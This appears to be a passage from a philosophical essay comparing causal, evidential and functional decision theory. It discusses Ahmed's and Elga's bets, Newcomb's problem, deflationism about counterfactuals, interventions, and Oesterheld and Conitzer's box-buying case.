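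U(A) = Σ C(K | not-D_A) × u(A, K)

Here C is your credence, K is a dependency hypothesis, u(A, K) is the value of taking A if K is true, and D_A is the proposition that one of the hypotheses you set aside for A is true. In the bet on the past, you set P aside when you evaluate Bet One, so Bet One is worth −$1. You set not-P aside when you evaluate Bet Two, so it is worth $2. Simone finds that betting is worth −$10 and refuses. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know that any outcome would break the laws, so you take both boxes as before.

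This resembles EDT a little, because you use different credences for different options, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that it is EDT. They set an outcome aside because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because taking the option would be evidence against it. Ahmed thinks a causal theory has to take such outcomes seriously, since CDT treats worlds as open to you even when they are certainly not actual. Sandgren and Williamson answer that a causal theorist can use facts about the actual world to decide which outcomes to consider, and then compare those outcomes causally.

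It is unclear how sure you need to be that an outcome breaks the laws before you set it aside. Suppose the rule requires certainty. If you are certain what P determines, Bet Two is better by $3. If you are only 99.9999% sure, you set nothing aside, and Bet One is better by at least $8. MacAskill complained that FDT's recommendations change abruptly in this way, and the complaint seems just as fair here. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring high confidence or knowledge, but they don't choose among the three.

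The theory also gives up one of Elga's verdicts. In his case about 1900, you know that keeping your hand down would break the laws if D and H were both true, so you set that outcome aside when you evaluate keeping it down. If you are nearly certain of D, you then expect only the bonus from keeping your hand down and M from raising it, so you raise it.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, so we need a theory that gets all of them right. On his account, the value of an option depends on how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where you take it and everything your decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. If there are no such worlds, the option can't be evaluated this way. Elga's summary of the remedy is, roughly, that you first assume the option is compatible with every truth you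 can't influence. When you consider Bet One, you therefore assume that P is false and expect to lose $1. When you consider Bet Two, you assume that P is true and expect to win $2.

On that rough summary, the theory may agree with EDT more often than a causal theorist would like. If you are certain of determinism, one-boxing is compatible with the laws and the past only if you will in fact take one box. Assuming that it is compatible therefore means assuming that you will one-box, which makes the box 99% likely to be full. Even with a credence of only 1% in determinism, one-boxing comes out about $3,900 ahead if you start out equally likely to take one box or two. Selective CDT avoids this by setting aside only outcomes that you know to be unlawful, so it needs an account of how much you have to know.

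### Letting the context decide

McNamara keeps CDT's definition of expected value and blames its users for paying too little attention to context. The two remarks about Fred can both be true, because mentioning a net changes which worlds count as most similar. He argues that CDT can give the right answers in Ahmed's cases once its users account for such changes, and that the agent can still regard herself as free.

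Elga had briefly suggested an approach of this kind. You would hold the laws fixed and let the distant past vary when you bet on the laws, but hold the past fixed and let the laws vary in the case about 1900. Each calculation uses only possible worlds, and you get both verdicts because you hold different things fixed in the two cases.

This view has to explain how the decision fixes the context. Holding fixed whatever the payoffs depend on gives the right answers when they depend only on the laws or only on the past. It doesn't work if by raising your hand you both endorse D and give up the bonus, because your payoff then depends on D and H together, and by Elga's second proof you can't hold both fixed. Elga thinks it isn't obvious what to do in mixed cases like this one. FDT has a similar problem, since a one-boxer and a two-boxer can each choose a context that supports what they already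 wanted to do.

### How close the parallel is

The repairs make quite different demands on what could have been the case.

| Way of supposing another act | What happens to the laws and the past | Does it need an impossible situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's small miracles | the laws vary | no |
| Goodman's and Dorr's accounts | the past varies | no |
| Elga's suggestion about context | one or the other varies | no |
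| Williamson and Sandgren, with the actual laws | the laws vary, but the bet is on the actual ones | no |
| Williamson and Sandgren, with impossible worlds | both stay the same | yes |
| Gallow's semantics | both stay the same | yes, unless then-clauses don't combine |

Selective CDT and Kment's proposal aren't in the table because they mainly restrict which situations an agent considers. Neither requires an impossible situation, although selective CDT can be combined with impossible worlds.

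The charge that CDT always evaluates something impossible is therefore false. A small miracle breaks our laws, but there are possible worlds with other laws, and the small-miracle account uses only those. The account gives bad advice about Ahmed's bets, but it still has content. An FDT agent whose function returns one-boxing has no possible world to use when she supposes a different output, because the function returns the same output for the same input whatever the laws and the past are.

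In a deterministic world, the laws and the past entail what an agent does, so she contradicts herself if she supposes a different act while holding the actual laws and past exactly fixed. But each of the three is possible alone, so she can remove the contradiction by holding less fixed. An FDT agent can't do the same, because her supposition is impossible even if she holds nothing else fixed.

FDT's impossible suppositions also leave more to work out than Williamson and Sandgren's. Williamson and Sandgren tell their agent to hold the laws and the past fixed and to allow one violation of the laws when she acts. They don't give a full ranking of worlds, but their instructions are enough for her to tell what would happen in the bet on L. If she has a twin, she takes the output of the twin's program to be whatever it actually is. An FDT agent has to work out what that program would return, and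 nobody has given her a general way to do so.

This also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about control. One principled objection to the claim that you control a function's output is that the output is the same in every possible situation. That objection doesn't apply to acts, because even if determinism is true, there are possible situations in which you act differently. A compatibilist, who thinks that determinism leaves room for free choice, can use those situations to explain your control over your acts. Their argument does work against an opponent who says that you control something only if it could have been different given the actual laws and past.

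Elga's cases show how an FDT agent might use the stronger impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to hold the laws of nature fixed when she supposes a different output, so she endorses D when she bets on the laws. In the case about 1900, she can also hold fixed the physical state of the world in that year. But H is a claim about what that state and the laws entail, and they entail that she raises her hand only if δ returns that act. If she supposes a different output, she can also suppose that H has a different truth value. She therefore raises her hand to get M, as an EDT agent would. To reason this way, she has to imagine that the same equations, applied to the same starting numbers, have a different solution. Williamson and Sandgren's agent instead keeps the solution the same and imagines acting contrary to it.

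## Causal decision theory without facts about what would have happened

The debate about Ahmed's bets mostly assumes that there is a fact about what would happen if you acted differently. Deflationists about counterfactuals deny this, or at least deny that the fact is independent of context and of anyone's model. FDT's critics say that nobody can tell what a predictor's program would return in an impossible case. If there are no facts about possible cases either, CDT might seem to have the same problem. How serious the problem is depends on what the deflationist denies, because some formulations of CDT rely on counterfactuals much less than others.

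### Three kinds of doubt

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Suppose you say that if you had let go of a cup, it would have fallen. According to physics, there is a minute chance that the cup would have done something else, so it might not have fallen, and Hájek concludes that your statement is false. This is the mildest kind of deflation, since it can still be true that the cup would very probably have fallen.

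Others think that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context or purpose. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that you have taken both boxes against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Many people can hear it as true that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have got $1,000,000. They can also hear it as true that she would still have predicted two boxes, so you would have got nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, W. V. Quine thought that examples of conflicting counterfactuals cast doubt on the idea of analysing counterfactuals systematically.

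The most thorough deflationists treat counterfactuals as features of a reasoner's model. The pragmatic FDT proposal ends with a note, labeled speculative, suggesting that there are only correlations and no causation. On this view, we say that flipping a switch turns on the light because we think the switch could have been in another position and the light would then have been different. We base this on other occasions when nobody touched the switch. Counterfactual worlds are thus incorrect models that work for nearly all causal reasoning, but a decision theory that takes them too literally will fail in extreme enough cases.

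*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) gives an example in which dependence varies with what people know. Ann and Ben must each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. She tells Ann that Ben will choose A, and tells Ben that Ann's choice will match his. Ann treats Ben's choice as fixed, while Ben treats Ann's choice as varying with his own. If dependence is a feature of a model, neither has to be wrong.

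*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* presents a narrower view, counterfactual nonrealism. It denies that there are facts about what would happen if a program returned something it doesn't, but accepts some other counterfactuals. On this view, the agent is uncertain what she will do, believes that she controls it, and reasons about each option as something that may turn out to be the case. This differs from reasoning about what would have happened, much as "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" differs from "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". You can accept the first on the evidence that somebody shot Kennedy, without any view about the second.

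### A sure loss that scores zero

Hájek's view causes trouble for the earliest formulation of CDT, which Stalnaker proposed and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed. If A > O again means "if you did A, outcome O would result", the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(A > O) × V(O)

Gallow illustrates the problem with a bet on a coin. You pay $100, and you get $1 back if the coin lands heads, so you are certain to lose either $99 or $100. But suppose "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" is false because the coin might land tails, and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" is false because it might land heads. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the bet is worth 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0. Declining is also worth $0, so the theory permits you to take the bet. If declining were certain to cost you one cent, the theory would require you to take it.

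Vacuism has the opposite effect because it makes too many conditionals true. The table below gives the value of the same bet under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the two conditionals | Weight on losing $99 | Weight on losing $100 | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is true, with even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$99.50 |
| Both are false, as on Hájek's view | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Both are true, as a vacuist would say if betting were impossible | 1 | 1 | −$199 |

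The weights sum to 1 only in the top row. In the other two rows, the recommendation can depend on where you set the zero of your utility scale, as in the calculation that made FDT's advice flip under vacuism. But vacuism applies only to impossible if-clauses, so it doesn't affect CDT's ordinary calculations. Hájek's view does affect them, because it applies to possible if-clauses, such as "if you took a bet on a coin".

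Causal decision theorists would have the vacuist's problem too if they used the "if" of classical logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its if-clause is false. *Decision theory* quotes an example about a piece of butter that somebody ate yesterday without heating it. On the classical reading, it is true both that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F and that it would not have melted if it had been heated to 150°F. An agent who used such conditionals could draw any conclusion about an act she wasn't going to perform.

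Stalnaker avoids both problems by holding that one of the two conditionals about the bet is true, even if nobody could find out which. On a weaker view, "either you would lose $99 or you would lose $100" is true although neither half is. Gallow points out that this isn't enough, because the formula uses the probability of each half, and both probabilities are still zero if neither half is true in any possible world.

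### Chances in place of outcomes

In 1981, Lewis proposed a formulation that doesn't need a fact about which way the coin would land:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, and V(A, K) is the value you expect if you do A and K is true. For the bet, you need only one hypothesis, that the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads if you took the bet. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, so you decline it.

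In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever you do and that it is empty whatever you do. If you think they are equally likely, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. The formula uses P(K), your probability for the hypothesis before you suppose anything about your act. If you used the probability of K given your act instead, you would get EDT's value for one-boxing, $990,000, because the probability that the box is full given that you one-box is 0.99.

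Lewis still relied on counterfactuals. He identified dependency hypotheses with sets of conditionals about what the chances would be if you chose each option, though he had misgivings. Someone who agrees with Hájek about cups and coins can accept these conditionals, because the possibility of an unlikely outcome doesn't refute a claim about chances.

Brian Skyrms went further because he wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals, which are ambiguous. His hypotheses describe the factors that are outside your influence when you decide and causally relevant to the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the main factor is what the box contains. Together with your act, these factors determine the chances of each outcome. Skyrms then defined "if I did A, the chance of C would be x" as true if the act and the factors together determine that chance. If anyone objected that counterfactuals shift with context,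 he could therefore specify which reading his theory used.

Gallow proves that Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas give the same values under certain conditions, mainly that your probabilities given an act and a hypothesis match the chances. So the choice between them matters mostly to someone who accepts the facts that one formula relies on but doubts those that the other relies on.

Skyrms's version needs a reliable way to tell which factors are outside your influence. Checking them one at a time isn't enough, as Gallow shows with a pair of photons. Each has a 50% chance of passing through a filter whatever you do, but you can choose whether their polarisations match or are opposite. The chance that both pass is 41% if they match and 9% if they are opposite, so you can influence whether both pass even though you can't influence whether each one does.

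### Supposition and valuing

James Joyce thinks there are sometimes no facts even about what the chances would have been. Suppose you had one more child than you will ever have. Joyce thinks there is no fact about the objective chance that she would have become a dentist, because nothing in the actual world makes one number more reasonable than another.

Joyce's formulation of CDT, like Howard Sobel's, uses the probabilities you get by imaging on an act. Joyce prefers to interpret these as your opinions about how likely things would be if you performed the act, but he requires them to match your expectations about chances only where there are facts about those chances. Suppose you are 80% sure that an option would give you a 50% chance of winning, and 20% sure that there is no fact about the chance. Your probability of winning, on the supposition that you take the option, must be at least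 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Your probability of losing must also be at least 0.4, so your probability of winning can be at most 0.6.

If there were no facts about chances, Joyce's limits would allow any probability from 0 to 1. You could still recognise that Gallow's bet is a sure loss without any fact about what would have happened. The probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 1, so the bet is worth between −$100 and −$99 whatever probability you give to heads. In Newcomb's problem, however, the limits alone would allow you to think that the opaque box would be full if you took one box and empty if you took both. To recommend two-boxing, a causal theorist has to add that supposing an act does not change the box's contents.

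That rule doesn't determine everything else in the supposed situation. In Schwarz's *Why would you do that?*, you are afraid of heights, so you sensibly stay away from the edge of a cliff. If supposing that you walk to the edge means supposing that you aren't afraid, walking there may look better than staying away, in which case the theory wrongly recommends it. If you suppose instead that you are still afraid and go because of a glitch in your brain, you would presumably turn round at once and consult a doctor. Neither situation is the one you should evaluate.

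Gallow suggested in the discussion that we hold certain presuppositions fixed when we suppose something. For example, if you had worn a pink shirt today, a friend who pays no attention to clothes might not have noticed. When we say this, we imagine that you put the shirt on in the morning, not that your shirt suddenly turned pink. In the cliff case, we could presuppose that people who act for a reason continue to be moved by it. Schwarz found this plausible for ordinary conversation but worried that some presuppositions are illegitimate in decision theory. Supposing that you put on a different shirt this morning, for instance, changes the past, and a similar change in Newcomb's problem could change the forecast. Gallow agreed that we still need to specify which presuppositions an agent may use when deciding.

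Andrew Bacon proposes identifying the conditional that matters in deliberation by its role in valuing, instead of starting with the English "if" and hoping that it suits decision theory. An act's value depends on how good things would be if you performed it, so the right conditional is the one that fits the way we value acts. On this approach, CDT isn't threatened if ordinary counterfactuals turn out to be false or to vary with context, because that would be a fact about English.

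The proposal works best when people already agree about what makes an act valuable. Suppose the box is full and you are going to take only that box. A two-boxer values taking both at $1,001,000, because the money is already there. An FDT agent values taking both at much less, because she expects the forecast to change with her function. Each can describe a conditional that fits how she values the act. The role therefore selects CDT's conditional only for someone who already values acts as CDT does.

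### Counterfactuals or causation

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 against basing decision theory on causation instead of counterfactuals, though that may seem the safest course for CDT if counterfactuals are in doubt. He thinks a theory based on counterfactuals is distinct from CDT proper, and better. Gallow replies that counterfactual decision theory is the most popular version of CDT.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window to break, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will deflect the other one and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the result you want, so the rule that you should do whatever causes good results seems to imply that you should throw. But the window would break anyway, and throwing takes effort. Counterfactuals correctly imply that you should do nothing.

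Gallow responds by distinguishing causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, which matters for whether you are to blame. But whether you throw doesn't influence whether the window breaks, so the breaking isn't under your control. He argues that CDT's founders were mainly concerned with influence, although they sometimes wrote loosely about causing good results. On this reading, CDT also tells you not to throw.

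Hedden's other objection is that an act can be valuable in itself. Suppose you can go for a walk or sit at home, and you will get either cake or jelly at dinner, whichever you do. A walk doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suggests that CDT ignores the fact that you want one. Gallow answers that V(A, K) is the value of the act together with the hypothesis. Say that a walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jelly or staying in with cake is worth 2, and staying in with jelly is worth 0. If cake and jelly are equally likely, the walk is worth 3 and staying in is worth 1. (Hedden also has an objection from determinism, which resembles Ahmed's.)

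These replies are convincing, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the name. One other difference bears directly on deflation. Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts there are facts about what the outcome would be should also doubt there are facts about what its chance would be. In that case, he would replace Lewis's formula with a theory like Joyce's.

Gallow's own account doesn't help a causal theorist who has given up counterfactuals altogether. He says that causal counterfactuals reveal what you control, and that they hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence. Counterfactuals and influence help to explain each other, but only to somebody who already accepts one of them. Skyrms can start from influence, provided there are facts about it.

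### What FDT can borrow

An FDT agent can write her own version of Lewis's formula, using hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on the output of δ. On one hypothesis, the predictor's forecast has a 99% chance of matching that output. On another, the forecast doesn't depend on δ, and the box has a 50% chance of being full. If she gives probability m to the first hypothesis and the rest to the second, one-boxing is better when m is above about 0.001, the same threshold as for the pragmatic FDT agent. So she can be very unsure how δ affects the forecast and still get FDT's verdict.

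The difficulty is saying what the hypotheses mean. Lewis requires every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every option, because otherwise V(A, K) is undefined. He says that a rational agent should never be certain enough of anything to give such a combination probability zero. For a bet on determinism, Gallow describes a world of this kind that contains trillions of your duplicates, all of whom choose differently from you. That world is bizarre but possible. If δ returns one-boxing, however, no possible world is one in which it returns two-boxing and L is true. The agent can leave some probability for having miscalculated δ, but she then needs to know what the predictor does in an impossible case, which is what the hypothesis was meant to describe.

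Replacing outcomes with chances doesn't help her either. If vacuism is true, every conditional about what the chances would be if δ returned two-boxing is true, so the two hypotheses no longer differ about two-boxing. Skyrms's version fails for the same reason. A set of factors can determine a single chance when combined with a possible act, but it entails every chance when combined with an impossibility.

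Joyce's approach transfers more easily, since Kocurek showed in his reply to Schwarz that an agent can have coherent probabilities after supposing something impossible. But causal theorists can use what we know about causes to apply their rule that supposing an act holds fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. An FDT agent needs a corresponding rule about which other computations to hold fixed. Bacon's approach transfers most easily, because an FDT agent can say that the right conditional is the one that fits how she values outputs of δ. This gives her conditional a role, but she can't learn from it which conditionals are true.

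Someone who thinks counterfactuals exist only in our models may find it strange to demand more than this. Chris_Leong says that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what the world would be like if a function returned a different value, except as a question about changes to our map of the world. He suggests forgetting some of what you know until several consistent models fit what is left. In the choice between $5 and $10, you forget everything about yourself except that you take the $5 with some probability. You then compare the possible probabilities, see that zero is best, and take the $10. No contradiction can arise, because you have forgotten the facts that would produce one.

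Chris_Leong also thinks this approach improves on CDT, which he says performs "world surgery": a person who has been a defector up to the moment of choice suddenly cooperates, while the rest of the world stays the same. He calls the result inconsistent, which is too strong as a general claim because Lewis's small miracles describe possible worlds. In Newcomb's problem, he prefers a consistent model in which you were a one-boxer all along, much as in the contingent reading. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* makes a similar suggestion, called policy-dependent source code, on which an agent who acted differently would have had different code. Its author grants that nothing determines which code the agent would have had, although in most decision problems this doesn't matter.

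FDT's defenders can avoid impossible worlds by having the agent forget which choice she will make, or by supposing that some code is different. They still have to decide what else she forgets, or whose code changes. In the smoking lesion, for example, an agent who forgets her choice might also forget what she knows about her lesion. If she forgets both and judges the remaining models by how people in them fare, she abstains, because abstainers do better. Chris_Leong describes his scheme as informal and leaves general techniques for forgetting to future work.

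### Whether interventions are circular

In 2026, a reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay conceded that it is unclear how to construct a graph of logical dependence, but argued that causal graphs have almost the same problem. Pearl explains causation in terms of interventions, which change a variable without affecting anything else except through that variable. But "affecting" is a causal notion, so the explanation seems circular. Another sympathetic reader raised a similar doubt about Lewis, asking whether there is any fact about which world with a different act is nearest.

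One answer is to define causation without mentioning interventions. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) builds its definition from functions, directed graphs and other notions such as contrast, and claims to avoid circularity because it doesn't rely on intervention or agency. If this works, the circularity is avoidable. FDT could try the same approach, since a function can have a value for an input it never receives. But FDT would still need a specified function from δ's possible outputs to the forecast, and the predictor's behaviour gives information about only one of those outputs.

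The more common answer is that experiments can test causal claims even if nobody can define "cause" without circularity. To find out whether a drug works, you assign it to patients by coin flip and compare the two groups. You have to assume that the coin flips aren't connected to recovery except through the drug, which is itself a causal assumption. But you can check it by using a different randomiser or looking for differences between the groups before treatment. If you believe the drug works and it does nothing, the experiment can show that you were wrong.

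Such experiments don't require facts about what would have happened to a particular patient. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) describe Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is watching who takes the drug and who recovers. Doing is giving people the drug and finding out how many recover. Imagining is asking whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. The statistician Philip Dawid has long advocated an approach to causal inference that includes seeing and doing but not imagining. Shpitser (2022) says this approach uses graphs and interventions but avoids any mention of counterfactual quantities.

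CDT can stop there too, because an agent making a decision needs to know what will happen if she does something, not what would have happened if she had done something else. She can even test CDT's claim about Newcomb's problem by playing many rounds in which a coin toss chooses the boxes after the predictor has made its forecast. If the predictor can't foresee the toss, the opaque box will be full about as often when the coin selects one box as when it selects two, as the causal graph implies.

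A coin cannot select the output of δ in this way. Using a coin to decide which program to install in an agent tests only the contingent reading, and causal theorists already accept the result. An FDT defender who expects an independent twin's choice to change as well has to say that this was the wrong experiment, but has no other experiment to offer.

The charge of circularity therefore shows that CDT and FDT both lack a definition that doesn't already rely on causal or logical notions, but it doesn't show that the problem is equally serious for both. People can discover that a causal graph is wrong without first settling what causation is. The proposals that come closest to a test for logical graphs compare either proofs or patterns in a reasoner's uncertainty, and neither approach has yet produced an agreed answer for a predictor who merely resembles the agent.

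This defence is compatible with a fairly deflationary view of causation. Electrical engineers usually think of voltage as causing current. In a device that supplies a constant current whatever you connect to it, current seems to cause voltage instead. But a contributor to *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* explains that you can also model the device as adjusting its voltage to keep the current steady. The direction of causation may then depend partly on the chosen model. Both models still have to predict the voltage that a meter will show when you connect a larger load.

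In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes also explains causation without appealing to independent facts about counterfactuals. On her account, causal relations correspond to the evidence we need when we decide on one thing in order to achieve another. Taking an umbrella is a cause of staying dry because of the evidence that deciding to take it provides about staying dry. A causal decision theorist who adopts this account has to explain why deciding to take one box doesn't count as a way of getting a million dollars, even though it is excellent evidence of getting it. The theorist can't simply answer that the decision wouldn't cause the money to be there, because the account is meant to explain what causing is.

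### Judging a model by its results

If there are no facts for a model to match, one could still judge it by how well its users do. CDT may lose some of its appeal by this standard. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* claims that a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, can be constructed against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones. It concludes that EDT has the right counterfactuals, but raises a separate concern about a problem in which EDT agents behave foolishly. A causal theorist's expectations differ in this way in Newcomb's problem. She thinks the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given that she takes one box, but no likelier to be full if she were to take one box than if she were to take two.

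The pragmatic FDT paper puts the complaint more strongly and says that a CDT agent can't believe in a reliable predictor of herself. In its example, a predictor runs the same program before and after the agent chooses, and then looks at the choice. The agent knows that the two runs will agree, but she holds both fixed when she supposes a different act. The paper's claim is an exaggeration, because she can be 99% sure that the forecast will match whatever she does. But she won't use that correlation to compare her options.

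In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a case where this costs you money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She predicted that you would buy at most one box, so at least one contains $3, and you must think that one or both of the boxes are at least 50% likely to contain the money. A box with that probability seems worth at least $1.50, so under CDT you buy a box. But whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so you receive $0.75 on average and lose $0.25.

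A causal theorist who believes in facts about what would have happened can say that the buyer judged her options correctly and that the seller exploits people who do so. A deflationist, who doesn't believe in such facts, has to defend the causal model by pointing to situations where it predicts well. One is when the buyer lets a coin that the seller can't foresee choose between the boxes. The chosen box will then contain money at least half the time, and the buyer will gain at least $0.50 on average. So the causal calculation is accurate when a coin chooses but inaccurate when the buyer chooses by following CDT. A deflationist who wants to keep CDT needs to explain why the coin's results should guide someone who is choosing for herself.
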